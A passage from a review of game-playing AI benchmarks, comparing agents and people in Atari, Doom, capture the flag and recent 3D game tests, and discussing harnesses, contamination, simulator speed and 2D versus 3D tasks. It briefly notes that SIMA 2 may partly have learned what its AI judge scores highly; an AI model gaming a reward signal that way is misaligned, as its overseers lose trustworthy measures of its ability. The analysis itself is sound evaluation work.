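The early maze studies compared agents with one professional player. Psychlab and Memory Maze also used one person each, so their human scores can't show how much people differ. The Animal-AI comparison included 52 children.

In Atari, the comparison depends heavily on which human is chosen. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the human world records for 58 games on the usual scale, where the reference player scores 100. The median record was about 4,400, while the median for Rainbow, a strong agent of the time, was 200. In a game with those two scores, the agent would be at "twice human level" but have less than 5% of the record. The paper describes the usual reference player as a beginner, although other papers call the same player a professional.

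Motivation affects human scores as well. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari testbed, points out that people often play without trying to get the highest score. They also bring knowledge to the game that a general-purpose learning program doesn't have.

Matches between people and agents don't need the scale, because the result is who wins. Two research groups ran such matches in the engines of Doom and Quake III Arena and got opposite results.

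### The Doom competitions of 2016 and 2017

Wydmuch and colleagues ran two contests in which learning agents, or bots, fought each other in ViZDoom. A bot's score was its "frags", the number of opponents it killed minus the number of times it killed itself. The bots received only the screen image a human player would see, including the health and ammunition display. The game ran in real time and did not pause for slow bots.

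Each contest had two tracks. In the first, the bots knew the map in advance and fought with rocket launchers. In the second, they fought on maps they had never seen, with several weapons to find.

In 2016, F1 won on the known map with 559 frags, and IntelAct won on the unknown maps with 256. No bot came close to human competence. The bots aimed and shot reasonably well, but they were poor at defending themselves, escaping and exploring, and they often circled one spot waiting for targets. They also seemed to forget opponents who left their view.

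The runner-up on the unknown maps, Arnold, died only 5 times in two hours of play, while the other bots died between 77 and 156 times. Its programmers had made it crouch constantly, which made it hard to hit because no bot in the contest could aim up or down. A human player would have aimed lower. A bot's record against other bots can therefore depend on a weakness all the bots share. The organisers disabled crouching the following year.

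The 2017 bots were better. Marvin, the new winner on the known map, scored 248 frags, about 50% more than F1, which the organisers had entered again for comparison. But one of the organisers could still beat every bot consistently and by a considerable margin, with some effort and concentration.

In 2017, the organisers measured how often an opponent was visible when a bot fired. The figure is usually close to 100% for human players, but it was 55% for the winner on the unknown maps, and no bot exceeded 76%. Certain wall textures made some bots fire wildly at the walls, which often kills a bot that is using a rocket launcher.

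The human side of this comparison is one person, who had organised the contests and presumably knew the bots' habits well.

### Capture the flag in DeepMind Lab

A year later, DeepMind reported agents that beat people in a first-person game. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used capture the flag, a team game run in DeepMind Lab. Each team has a flag at its base. A player scores by touching the other team's flag and carrying it home, provided their own flag is still there. Players can tag opponents with a beam. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and is sent back to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

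The indoor maps were mazes of rooms and corridors. A program generated a new one for every game, so the agents could not memorise a layout, and rotated it at random to stop them from navigating by the sky. The outdoor set had 1,000 hilly maps, ten of which the researchers kept for testing.

An agent learned nothing when its only reward came at the end of the game, after 4,500 decisions, for winning or losing. The researchers therefore let each agent develop its own reward values for the 13 events the game recognises, such as picking up a flag or being tagged while carrying one.

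Thirty agents trained side by side, each playing with and against others of similar skill. From time to time, the training program compared two of them. The weaker one copied the stronger one's network, reward list and training settings, and the program then randomly changed a few of the copied values by 20%. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, while their rewards evolved according to who won. At first the reward for picking up the enemy flag was high. It later shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled.

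Each agent also had an external memory and two recurrent networks, one updating at every step and the other every few steps. Each agent played about 450,000 games, which would take a person more than four years without a break.

### The human tournament

Forty people with experience of first-person games played in five tournaments of eight people each. They received instructions and played two practice games against simple scripted bots. Each then played seven games on new indoor maps, in teams of two that mixed people and agents at random. Nobody knew which players were agents, and the human players were not allowed to talk to each other.

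Jaderberg and colleagues calculated a rating for each type of player with the Elo system from chess, adapted to teams. A team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings, and if one team is stronger by d points, its chance of winning is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If every agent were rated 100 points above every person, a team of two agents would lead a team of two people by 200 points and win 76% of the time. Because each person played few games, the researchers pooled the people into two groups, the strongest 20% and the rest.

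In DeepMind's graph of ratings during training, the agents overtook the weaker group of human players after about 100,000 games and the stronger group after about 180,000, and they ended far above both. A team of two people captured 16 fewer flags per game, on average, than a team of two agents. People beat a pair of agents only when teamed with an agent, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the other participants.

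In another test, two professional game testers, who could talk freely, had time to study a fixed pair of agents on one complicated map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours the testers were winning consistently. They had mapped the routes the agents used most and learned to avoid them when carrying the flag. When the map changed with every game, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice.

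The agents in this test did not learn between games, so they could not adapt once the testers found a weakness. They were therefore much stronger against new opponents than against people who had time to study them. The testers' 25% win rate is also probably a rough estimate. The percentages would fit 4 wins and 1 draw in 16 games, or a multiple of those numbers. If there were only 16 games, the testers' true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 52%.

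### How much of the advantage was speed and aim?

A player with faster reactions and better aim can win without better tactics. Jaderberg and colleagues could not measure reaction time directly during a game, so they timed how long players took to fire at an opponent who had just come into view. The agents took 258 milliseconds on average, and the people took 559. The agents also landed 80% of their attempted tags, compared with 48% for the people.

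The human players were better at long range. They made 17% of their tags from more than five map units away, compared with 0.5% for the agents, probably because they saw a sharper picture and could aim more finely.

To test how much accuracy mattered, the researchers made the game ignore some of the agents' successful tags, without retraining the agents. Against scripted bots of medium skill, cutting the agents' accuracy to 40%, below the human level, lowered their chance of winning from 100% to 90%. At human accuracy, they still beat the bots more often than people did, but their average lead in flags was about the same as people's. Much of the agents' margin in this test therefore came from accurate tagging.

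The same change also made the agents take longer to make a successful tag. They won as often as before when their average time was 375 milliseconds or less, and they won 85% of games at 448 milliseconds. People took 627 milliseconds, so this test never slowed the agents to human speed.

A year later, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, described a better test. They trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, a delay comparable to the reaction times reported for human video game players. People won more often against these agents, but still lost most games:

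| Human players | Share of games won against delayed agents |
|---|---|
| Professional testers | 30% |
| Strong players | 21% |
| Intermediate players | 12% |

The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, but they captured, picked up and recovered more flags. Their remaining advantage therefore seems to come mainly from moving around the map and choosing what to do, the skills the Doom bots had lacked. Similar numbers of tags do not prove equal accuracy, however, because a player who misses more can make up for it by firing more often.

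These results come from a simplified Quake with one gadget and no other weapons. By 2019, DeepMind had extended the method to the full game on maps used in professional play, where its agents were "starting to challenge" its researchers in test matches.

### Shooters since 2019

Some later research on shooters has aimed for agents that play like people rather than beat them. *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024) describes a network, trained on recordings of professionals, that controls how bots move in a team shooter. The researchers asked people to rank the movement in videos of human and bot games, and had a few people play with and against the bots. These tests measure how humanlike a bot is, so a bot can do well on them and still lose.

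*Pixels to Play* (2025) presents a single model that plays many 3D games in a humanlike way, working directly from the screen. The model can play relatively simple games, and its developers expect more complex ones to require a much longer memory of past play.

The best-documented recent victory over human players is in a strategy game rather than a shooter. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that competed in the game's public ranking against motivated opponents with years of experience. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during the test. It won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the community considers the best ever, and won 32 and lost 18 against another top player.

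The developers also calculated a plausible lower bound for their agent's true win rate. The agent won all 13 rated games against a rival program, but the bound is only 79%, because an agent with that win rate would still win 13 in a row about once in 20 attempts. The capture-the-flag study would have been more convincing with a public ranking of this kind, because opponents could then have studied the agents for weeks.

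### What has to match

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, list seven ways in which a contest between a person and a machine can be unfair. They include the player's inputs and controls, experience of the game, computing power, emotions such as fear, and general knowledge of the world. The capture-the-flag study shows how many of these can differ even when both sides play the same game from the same viewpoint:

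| Condition | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 84 × 84 pixels | A sharper image |
| Frame rate | 15 images per second | 60 per second |
| Controls | 540 possible actions, with two turning speeds in each direction | Finer and more frequent control |
| Information | First-person view | First-person view |
| Practice in this game | About 450,000 games | Two games |
| Prior knowledge | None | Written rules and years of other games |

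The first three differences favour people in theory, but people can't make full use of 60 images per second because their eyes and hands are too slow. The agents played in real time on the same computers as the people, without the pauses that most testbeds allow.

Differences in information can decide a game. In the strategy game StarCraft II, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals when it could see the whole map at once, apart from areas the game hides from every player. DeepMind then made it move a camera as people do, and it lost its next match to one of the same professionals. In Dota 2, OpenAI's agents could read the health of every visible character at once, whereas people had to click on each in turn. Giving both sides the same pixels helps, but Canaan and colleagues point out that a program can still use them to judge whether an opponent is within range far more exactly than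 a person can.

Prior knowledge usually favours people. Someone new to a game will guess that they should collect a coin, attack a spider and avoid a fire, while an agent trained from scratch has to discover each of these by trial and error. Practice favours the agents, and it is hard to say how many games of capture the flag would make up for a childhood of other games. Reporting the whole learning curve is more informative than comparing agents and people at one moment. The capture-the-flag agents needed almost a year of continuous play to pass the weaker group of people, who had practised for ten minutes.

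Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require a machine that was essentially a human being, and that success in one game can't establish human-level intelligence. They still see some value in such contests. Researchers can answer narrower questions by removing one of the agent's advantages and measuring what remains, as DeepMind did with the 267-millisecond delay. They can also give human players the agent's handicap, as the Psychlab researchers did with image resolution.

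## What do scores mean when the player is a pretrained model?

A pretrained model is a large language or vision-language model trained on general data before it plays the game. That training gives it much of the knowledge of games that people have and agents trained from scratch lack. It can read instructions and probably recognise that a coloured line on a small map marks a route. But it may need many seconds to choose an action, and it can't press keys itself. Software called a harness sends it screenshots, keeps its notes and turns its replies into keystrokes. The score therefore depends on the model, the harness, whether the game pauses while the model responds, and what the model had already learned about the game.

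### Missions from Grand Theft Auto V

*GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a test based on Grand Theft Auto V, a 2013 crime game set in an open city. The researchers used walkthrough videos to divide 75 of its story missions into stages, which they turned into 150 tasks. Commercial games don't usually let an outside program read their engine state, so the researchers rebuilt 103 of the tasks in a different 3D city that runs on the browser engine Babylon.js. There, the scoring program can check exactly where everything is. The other 47 tasks are shooting and sniping exercises on images from the real game.

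On each turn, the model receives a screenshot and replies with the keys to press, how long to hold each one (at most a second) and any mouse movement. For example, holding W for 1 second and A for 0.17 seconds drives a car forward with a slight correction to the left. The game runs for that second, then pauses until the model replies again. The model gets up to 300 turns in the 3D world and 20 in a shooting task. Its prompt explains the controls, the map symbols and the rules of each type of task, so it doesn't have to discover them.

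The model gets no credit for partial success. When following a car to its destination, the model fails as soon as it falls more than 200 metres behind. To intercept a car, it must ram the car and then hold it almost still for 1.5 seconds. To escape the police, it must stay out of their view for 60 seconds in a row.

Chen and colleagues ran six models three times each. Three experienced players who had finished the original game also tried every task once. The table shows the success rates (%) of the people and of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The simple harness gives the model at most its last ten turns in the 3D tasks. The other is Codex, OpenAI's agent software, which keeps a longer history and summarises it when it grows too long.

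| Task type | Tasks | Astra, simple harness | Astra, Codex | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 16 | 97.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Indoors | 8 | 95.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Climbing | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Water | 11 | 97.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Driving | 20 | 66.7 | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| Flying | 8 | 0 | 8.3 | 45.8 |
| Following | 6 | 83.3 | 94.4 | 100 |
| Interception | 13 | 5.1 | 41.0 | 82.1 |
| Evasion | 16 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 81.3 |
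| Shooting | 24 | 76.4 | 73.6 | 88.9 |
| Sniping | 23 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 95.7 |
| All tasks | 150 | 66.4 | 70.9 | 89.8 |

The best model scored 19 points below people overall, but the gap was wider on the harder tasks. Both passed all 40 walking, indoor, climbing and water tasks. On the other 110, the model passed about 60% and people 86%. The eight flying tasks are a weak basis for comparison because there are so few and even experienced players failed more than half of their attempts. The gap was clearer on evasion tasks, where people usually succeeded and the model usually failed.

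Chen and colleagues also looked for the first mistake in 900 recorded attempts by the six models, and could classify it in 565. In 63% of these, the model pressed the wrong control, pressed it for too long or too short a time, or reacted too late. Misreading the scene accounted for 20% and bad planning for 17%. In one flying task, GPT-6.1 Sol, a related OpenAI model, reduced the throttle when the plane was already falling at 9 metres per second, pulled up too late and crashed. While trying to intercept a car in another task, it rammed the car but kept accelerating and drove past, so the car got away.

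### When the game does not wait

Most testbeds pause the game between actions. This matters little for a small, fast network, but it can determine whether a pretrained model succeeds. Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-6.1 Sol and the Codex harness on the 103 3D tasks. When the game kept running while the model was thinking, its success rate fell from 62.1% to 39.8%. Success on following, interception and evasion tasks fell to zero, while success on walking and indoor tasks stayed at 100%.

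When the game kept running while the model thought, the average task took 32 turns and 448 seconds of game time, or about 14 seconds per turn. The model's actions lasted less than a second, so it spent about 13 seconds of each turn thinking. In the evasion tasks, the police catch a player who stays in their view for three seconds.

The delay also affected tasks without a moving target. The model passed 23 fewer tasks than it had with pauses. Following, interception and evasion tasks account for only 10 of the 23, because the model had passed few of the interception and evasion tasks even then. The other 13 were driving and water tasks, in which a car or boat may keep moving while the model decides what to do.

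*OmniGameArena* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces twelve new games built in Unreal Engine 5 and measures the effect of thinking time, excluding network delays. In one mode, the game pauses while the model thinks, then advances by the same amount of time before carrying out the model's action. In a monster-shooting game, GPT-5.5 destroyed 46% of the enemies' total health when thinking used no game time and about 6% when it did.

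In another of these games, LastStand, the floor tiles fall away one by one and the player has to survive. Claude Opus 4.6 lasted 15% of the time limit when thinking used no game time and 25% when it did. The best strategy is to stand on a safe tile and hardly move, so a slow player makes fewer fatal steps. But the difference could be due to chance, because there were only five attempts in each mode and the results varied widely.

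Even when the game pauses, the length of each action affects the score. GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate was 62.1% when Chen and colleagues limited key presses to one second, 66.3% with a half-second limit, and 60.5% with a two-second limit. The model could have chosen short presses under any of these limits, but it made longer ones when allowed. The half-second limit gave it more frequent views of the game, but required almost twice as many turns and 2.6 times as much input text and images.

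### How much of the score comes from the harness?

All six models in GTAGym scored higher with Codex than with the simple harness, by between 0.9 and 10.0 points. Astra's interception rate rose from 5.1% to 41.0%. In a motorcycle chase, the longer history available with Codex helped Astra recall that one approach had been blocked and try another.

Summaries can also hurt performance. With Codex, the instruction appears only in the first screenshot, so the model has to carry it forward itself. Kimi K3 correctly understood that it had to reach a rooftop, but began pursuing a driving goal after its history was compressed. GLM-5.3 Flash confused two map symbols early on and carried the mistake into later decisions. The two set-ups differ in where the instruction appears and in how the harness keeps the history, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

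*PokeGym* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept the model the same and changed the harness much more. Its 114 tasks take place in *Pokémon Legends: Z-A*, which is set in a crowded 3D city. A program checks success by reading the game's memory, but the model receives only images. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 37.2% of attempts with a plain harness and in 60.2% with one that a search program had improved.

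The search runs for ten rounds per task. In each round, a language model uses recordings of earlier attempts to propose three new versions of the harness. Each version consists of written advice, image adjustments such as cropping or higher contrast, and macros, which are short programs that combine several moves, for instance to get free after running into a wall. A small network predicts which version will do best, and only that one is tried in the game.

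The 23-point gain is larger than the gap between GPT-5.4 and a much weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, when both used the plain harness (37.2% against 17.5%), so a table of scores from different harnesses could rank the models in the wrong order. The search also learns from repeated attempts at the same task from the same saved position, so part of the gain comes from practice and the 60.2% is not a first-try score.

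Zhang and colleagues also removed the parts of the harness one at a time. Success fell to 39.8% without the image adjustments, a larger drop than without the advice or the macros, and they conclude that perception is the main bottleneck. However, EvoTest, an older search method that changes only the advice and the macros, reached 47.9% with the same model. The 39.8% therefore reflects both the importance of vision and how well Zhang and colleagues' search works without image adjustments.

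A comparison can be unfair even when every model uses the same harness. *SpatialWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, without special training, on 760 tasks in eight simulated environments, from kitchens to city streets, with one common set of controls. The best model, GPT-5, succeeded in 17.4% of the tasks. On a subset of the tasks, the researchers varied how many earlier turns the model could see and how it specified its movements. The best setting differed from model to model, so any single choice gives some models an advantage.

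### Has the model met the game before?

A pretrained model may already have read guides to a well-known game, seen pictures of it and learned its rules. Researchers call this contamination, because the score then mixes what the model works out during play with what it remembers. Lin and colleagues checked for it by showing a pretrained model screenshots and asking it to name each game and describe its rules. The model recognised all 6 games in the benchmark lmgame-Bench and all 12 in another, Orak, and described how they all worked. It recognised none of the 12 new games in OmniGameArena but still described the rules of half of them correctly.

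A person who had never seen those games could probably guess many of the rules too, because games of the same type look alike. Building a new game therefore prevents a model from remembering that game, but the model can still use what it knows about similar ones. The check also doesn't measure how much recognition raises the score. Measuring that would require comparing scores on the same task with familiar and unfamiliar rules.

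GTAGym has some protection against contamination. Its missions come from a famous game with many online walkthroughs, but the city is rebuilt with a different layout, so a memorised street map is useless. Knowing how such missions usually go may still help. The shooting tasks are less well protected because they use images from the real game.

Models can also learn too much about one level during the test. In OmniGameArena, four models played LastStand in rounds of five attempts. After each round, each model reviewed its recordings and rewrote a short page of advice for the next round. Claude Opus 4.7 survived for 31% of the time limit at first and 93% with its best advice.

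Lin and colleagues then changed the game so that groups of neighbouring tiles fell together. The same advice cut Opus 4.7's score by 76% compared with playing without advice. The Claude Opus and Gemini models had learned to move as little as possible, with rules such as "stand still unless your tile is red". GPT-5.5 had gained the least on the original game, but its advice to move briefly and then look again raised its score on the changed one by 79%.

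The agents that memorised one tower in Obstacle Tower failed in the same way, but the Opus models' shortcut is easier to diagnose because it is written in plain English rather than hidden in a network's weights.

### Training a pretrained model in game worlds

A pretrained model can also learn by trial and error. GTAGym includes a generator that creates new tasks within limits set by the researcher, such as a route length or number of turns. Chen and colleagues used it to make 50 walking tasks, kept apart from the routes in the test, and trained Qwen3.8-27B on them. They adjusted only a small set of added weights and left the rest of the model unchanged. The reward at the end of each attempt was

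R = S + 0.3 × (1 − S) × P − 0.1 if the attempt took more than 100 turns

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and P is the share of the distance to the goal that the model covered. A model that gets 80% of the way and fails within 100 turns earns 0.24. One that arrives after 150 turns earns 0.9. Without the distance term, a failed attempt that almost reached the goal would earn the same as one that never left the start.

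After training, success on the test's walking tasks rose from 54.2% to 72.9%. Climbing rose from 46.7% to 73.3% and water tasks from 57.6% to 69.7%, although the model had practised neither. Driving stayed at 3.3%, and flying and interception at zero. Shooting fell from 73.6% to 68.1%. The trained model was better at noticing that an action had no effect and trying something else, which helps when it gets stuck while walking but can't help it learn when to brake while driving.

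The researchers then tested both versions in the real Grand Theft Auto V on 100 navigation and interaction tasks, again with pauses. People watched the recordings for the game's own signs that a task was complete. Success rose from 15% to 23%, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because with one attempt per task, two equally good models would differ by eight or more successes about one time in six.

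The real game also seems harder than the rebuilt one. If the untrained model had matched its success rate in the rebuilt city on each type of task, it would have passed about eight more of the 100 real tasks.

Google DeepMind trained its SIMA agents on a much wider range of games. The first, from 2024, could follow short instructions such as "go to the campfire" in several 3D games. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a successor built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's general-purpose model. This agent sees only the screen and acts with a keyboard and mouse.

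DeepMind trained SIMA 2 in three research environments and seven licensed commercial games, including *No Man's Sky*, *Valheim* and *Goat Simulator 3*. Most of the training data came from people. In one setup, one person gave live instructions and another carried them out, so each instruction came before the actions it explained. Gemini Pro added written reasoning and dialogue to some of the recordings. The team mixed in ordinary Gemini training data to preserve the model's general abilities, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

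The team judged success in three ways:

- **Engine state**, in the research environments and Minecraft.
- **Programs that read the screen**, in the commercial games. For example, a program can look for the message that appears when a player picks up an item.
- **Human raters**, where no program could decide. Five people watched each video.

A message can appear by accident while the agent is doing something else, so in many tasks the team required the message to stay on screen for several seconds. In some tasks, they also limited how many actions the agent could take after finishing. An agent that doesn't detect its own success and keeps going fails these tests.

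SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced players, though it was still well behind them in combat. The players had the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and did better without them. Training also lowered the model's scores below those of the original Gemini, by 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test, in relative terms.

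Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of the tasks that programs could check, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. The team concluded that general training alone does not teach a model to act in 3D worlds. More recent results weaken this claim, since GPT-6 Astra passed 70.9% of the GTAGym tasks without practising them. However, the two tests are not directly comparable because GTAGym pauses for the model and explains the controls at length.

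The team also tested SIMA 2 in games it had not trained on. In Minecraft, it succeeded at least once at 26 of 50 types of task, while the first SIMA succeeded at two. People recruited for comparison, who had never played these games, succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample in ASKA, a Viking survival game. First attempts matter because people learned a game's basics within two or three tasks. The Minecraft comparison favours the model, which was pretrained on a great deal of text about the game. ASKA was first released in 2024, so it is a fairer test. The team warns against reading much into either comparison, because people failed mostly by running out of time and agents mostly by exploring badly.

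### Worlds generated by a model

Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model, starts from a written description or an image and generates each new view of a world in response to the player's keys. An agent can't have memorised a world that didn't exist before the test. But no game engine records where things are, so a program can't check whether the agent has reached its goal.

The SIMA Team first tried SIMA 2 in realistic-looking streets and landscapes made by Genie 3. The agent could walk to places a person named, although it had trained only in games and research environments. The demonstration did not include success rates.

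The team then let the agent practise in generated cities and tested it in generated natural landscapes. Gemini watched a video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent trained on these scores. It improved on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the landscape tasks.

The same kind of judge supplied both the training signal and the final score, so part of the improvement may come from learning what the judge scores highly. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of videos, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In the test of AI-built games described earlier, an AI judge was consistent but gave higher scores than people did.

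The team used the same method in ASKA, where an independent check was possible. Gemini eventually gave the agent a higher average score than it gave people with hours of experience in the game. A person then guided the agent through the game's normal sequence of tools and buildings. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than SIMA 2 had before this practice. The generated worlds have no built-in milestones, so a similar check there would need human raters.

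## Would a simpler benchmark give the same answer?

Training an agent in a 3D world takes a lot of computing, and some of the questions in earlier sections, such as whether an agent can remember one colour, hardly seem to need it. Grid worlds, which are 2D environments made of squares, need much less. Some researchers have run the same task in both kinds of world, and others have checked whether small benchmarks rank learning methods in the same order as large ones. The simpler test often gives the same answer, but it can fail in ways that are hard to notice without running the more complex one.

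### What a billion frames cost

In 2016, Beattie and colleagues timed DeepMind Lab with an agent that acted at random, so almost all the time went on simulating and drawing the game. In a small maze at 84 × 84 pixels, one copy ran at 997 frames per second with a graphics card and 200 on the processor alone. Running a billion frames takes about 12 days with the card and 58 without it, not counting any learning. At 320 × 240, with eleven times as many pixels, the speed fell by only 5% with the card but dropped to 27 frames per second without it.

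Running a hundred copies at once shortens the wait but needs a hundred times the hardware. Newer simulators such as *PyBatchRender* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2026) save hardware too. Unity and Godot usually exchange messages with the learning program, which often limits even simple scenes to between 2,000 and 4,000 frames per second. PyBatchRender draws many worlds as tiles of one large picture, in a single pass, and leaves the picture on the graphics card for the learning program to read. Madrona, an older system, also runs many worlds together on the card, but researchers have to write their environments in C++.

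| What runs | Frames per second | Time for a billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab maze, 2016 processor | 200 | 58 days |
| DeepMind Lab maze, 2016 graphics card | 997 | 12 days |
| Simple scenes in Unity or Godot, usual connection | 2,000–4,000 | 3–6 days |
| PPO learning from images, RTX 4090 card | 30,000–50,000 | 6–9 hours |
| Madrona, cart balancing a pole, same card | 403,000 | 41 minutes |
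| PyBatchRender, cart balancing a pole, same card | 1.6 million | 10 minutes |

The last two rows are for a scene with a few plain shapes at 64 × 64 pixels, and a furnished maze would probably run much more slowly. But drawing is no longer always the bottleneck. Suppose a computer alternates between drawing frames and learning from them, and learns at 40,000 frames per second. With a game engine that draws 3,000 frames per second, a billion frames take about four days. With Madrona they take 7.6 hours, and with PyBatchRender, which draws four times as fast as Madrona, they take 7.1 hours. Rudakov and colleagues conclude that beyond 50,000 to 100,000 frames per second, developers should work on ease of use rather than speed. HASARD, a safety benchmark built on the Doom-based ViZDoom, already reaches the lower figure on ordinary hardware.

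Not using images at all saves more time. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) presents a 2D survival game that gives the agent its current view as a list of 8,268 numbers. The game and the learning program both run on one graphics card, with up to 4,096 copies of the game in parallel, and a billion steps of play and training take about an hour. At the researchers' own playing speed, a billion steps would take more than six years of continuous play. The image version runs about ten times more slowly.

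The computation needed to process images has slowed memory research most. Morad and colleagues report that training one policy in a popular 3D benchmark can take several weeks on a graphics card, whereas many of the memory networks in their POPGym tasks train within two hours. A group with a fixed budget can therefore repeat a small experiment dozens of times, while much of the evidence in earlier sections came from five runs or fewer.

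### First-person mazes without a game engine

Researchers can also keep the first-person view and drop the game engine. *JAXenstein* does this with ray casting, the rendering technique used in the 1992 shooter Wolfenstein 3D. The world is a floor plan of square tiles. For each column of the image, the program traces a ray from the agent's position, from one tile boundary to the next, until it meets a wall. The distance to the wall determines how the column looks. A 64-pixel-wide image needs 64 rays, and each ray needs only a few checks.

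On one processor core, the benchmark ran about six times as fast as ViZDoom. Part of that lead came from the time spent shrinking ViZDoom's images to 64 × 64 pixels for the agent, and without that step the benchmark was about three times as fast. The developers also report much faster training, but that comparison used different learning software as well as different simulators, so we can't tell how much of the speedup came from the simulator.

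The tradeoff is that ray casting over tiles can't draw stairs, jumps or differences in height, and objects are flat pictures. The first release also has no enemies or shooting, so its Doom levels involve only finding a way through rooms and collecting medical kits.

The benchmark includes copies of six DeepMind Lab mazes, and recurrent agents did poorly in the easiest of them. This is surprising, because in 2016 even a memoryless agent did well in a small Lab maze with a fixed goal. The two experiments differ in several ways:

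- **Rewards.** The 2016 mazes contained fruit, so an agent earned points for wandering about. The newer benchmark's map format has symbols for walls, doors, keys and goals, but none for fruit.
- **Help during training.** The best agents of 2016 also received their own speed and learned to predict depth. The newer agents had at most a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.
- **Selection.** The 2016 scores are averages of the best five of 64 runs with random settings. The newer results come from five runs per method.
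- **Training length.** The newer paper's list of settings leaves out the number of training steps, and a short run could produce the same failure.

The missing fruit is a likely cause. The benchmark's "simple" level has one start and one goal in a small space, yet the plain recurrent agent could not learn it without an exploration bonus.

Results are more favourable in a 2D version of the same mazes than in the first-person version. Tao and colleagues used the two smaller mazes in their POBAX benchmark, with a new start and goal each time and a view of only the 3 × 2 squares in front of the agent. Recurrent agents trained with a similar method made progress in both, though only with 256 and 512 copies running at once. Nobody yet knows whether the images, the rewards or the amount of training made the difference. Adding fruit to the first-person copy would be an easy first check.

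### One task in two and three dimensions

DeepMind has run the most careful comparison of 2D and 3D versions of one task. *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen et al., 2019) tests whether an agent can follow an instruction that combines familiar words in a new way. For example, an agent that has learned "lift the pencil" and "put the picture frame on the bed" should be able to put the pencil on the bed.

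The agent had ten objects to learn. In training, it practised lifting all ten but putting only three of them on the bed. In the test, it had to put the other seven there. The researchers built the task twice and used the same design of network, with an LSTM for memory, in both versions:

- **In the grid world**, the agent saw the whole room of 9 × 9 squares from above and could move in four directions. It picked up an object by stepping onto its square and put it down by walking to the bed.
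- **In Unity**, the agent saw a room in first person and had 26 actions for moving, looking, gripping and turning objects. A simple "find" instruction took about 20 decisions, against six in the grid.

They then added a third version, a grid world whose view scrolled with the agent and showed only the 5 × 5 squares centered on it. The table shows the average and standard deviation across five agents per version.

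| Version | Training accuracy | Accuracy on the seven held-out objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, fixed view from above | 0.99 | 0.40 ± 0.14 |
| Grid world, view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 ± 0.14 |
| Unity room | 0.99 | 0.63 ± 0.06 |

All three agents could do the training task, so they differed only on the test. The usual Unity version of the task has three small objects in the room. If that was also true here, an agent that put a random object on the bed would score 0.33, and the agent with the fixed view scored barely higher than that.

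The scrolling view closed most of the gap, and there are two possible reasons. The agent could no longer see the whole room, which may have forced it to remember more. Or the agent may have learned more easily because it always appeared in the same place on the screen. With a fixed view, the network has to learn that "the bed is two squares to my right" calls for the same move even though it produces a different picture in each part of the room. With a centred view, it always produces the same picture.

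To separate these explanations, Hill and colleagues made the scrolling window twice as large as the room, which kept the agent in the centre and everything visible. Accuracy on held-out objects was 0.64 ± 0.04, about the same as with the small window, so limited sight was not the cause. They also tested whether the agent in the fixed view lost track of itself when a carried object covered it. Making the agent visible behind the object did not help (accuracy was 0.38, against 0.42 without the change).

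With five agents per version, only large differences are reliable, such as the one between Unity and the fixed view. Hill and colleagues give p < 0.005 for that difference, although the ordinary two-sided test on their figures gives about 0.008. The improvement from scrolling is less certain, with p just under 0.05. The 0.03 difference between the scrolling grid and Unity is too uncertain to show which does better, since the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points in the grid's favour to 19 in Unity's.

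A second task gave weaker support for 3D. Agents learned to find objects by colour and shape, but never saw a red or green hat or ice lolly until the test. They chose correctly 97% of the time in DeepMind Lab and 91% in a matching grid world. The difference was not significant (p = 0.20), but this doesn't prove that the two worlds are equivalent, because both scores are close to the maximum and leave little room for a difference.

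A moving camera may also help by showing each object from many angles. To test this, the researchers trained a network on still images from the start of each Lab episode, with the same instructions, and asked it only whether the correct object was on the left or the right. It answered correctly on 80% of new combinations, while the agent that walked up to the objects succeeded on all of them. The still images showed the objects from further away, and the network also did worse in training (95% against 100%), so distance may explain part of the gap.

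The number of training objects mattered at least as much as the type of world. In a larger version of the Unity task, agents that practised placing about twenty objects instead of three later placed held-out objects correctly more than 90% of the time. In another test in the same room, agents had to follow instructions such as "find something that is not a box". Their accuracy with held-out objects rose from 0.40 to 0.78 when the number of training objects increased from 6 to 100.

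A researcher using the ordinary grid world would therefore have underestimated this network. But centring the view on the agent fixed the problem, and it takes far less computing than a 3D engine.

### 2D copies of memory mazes

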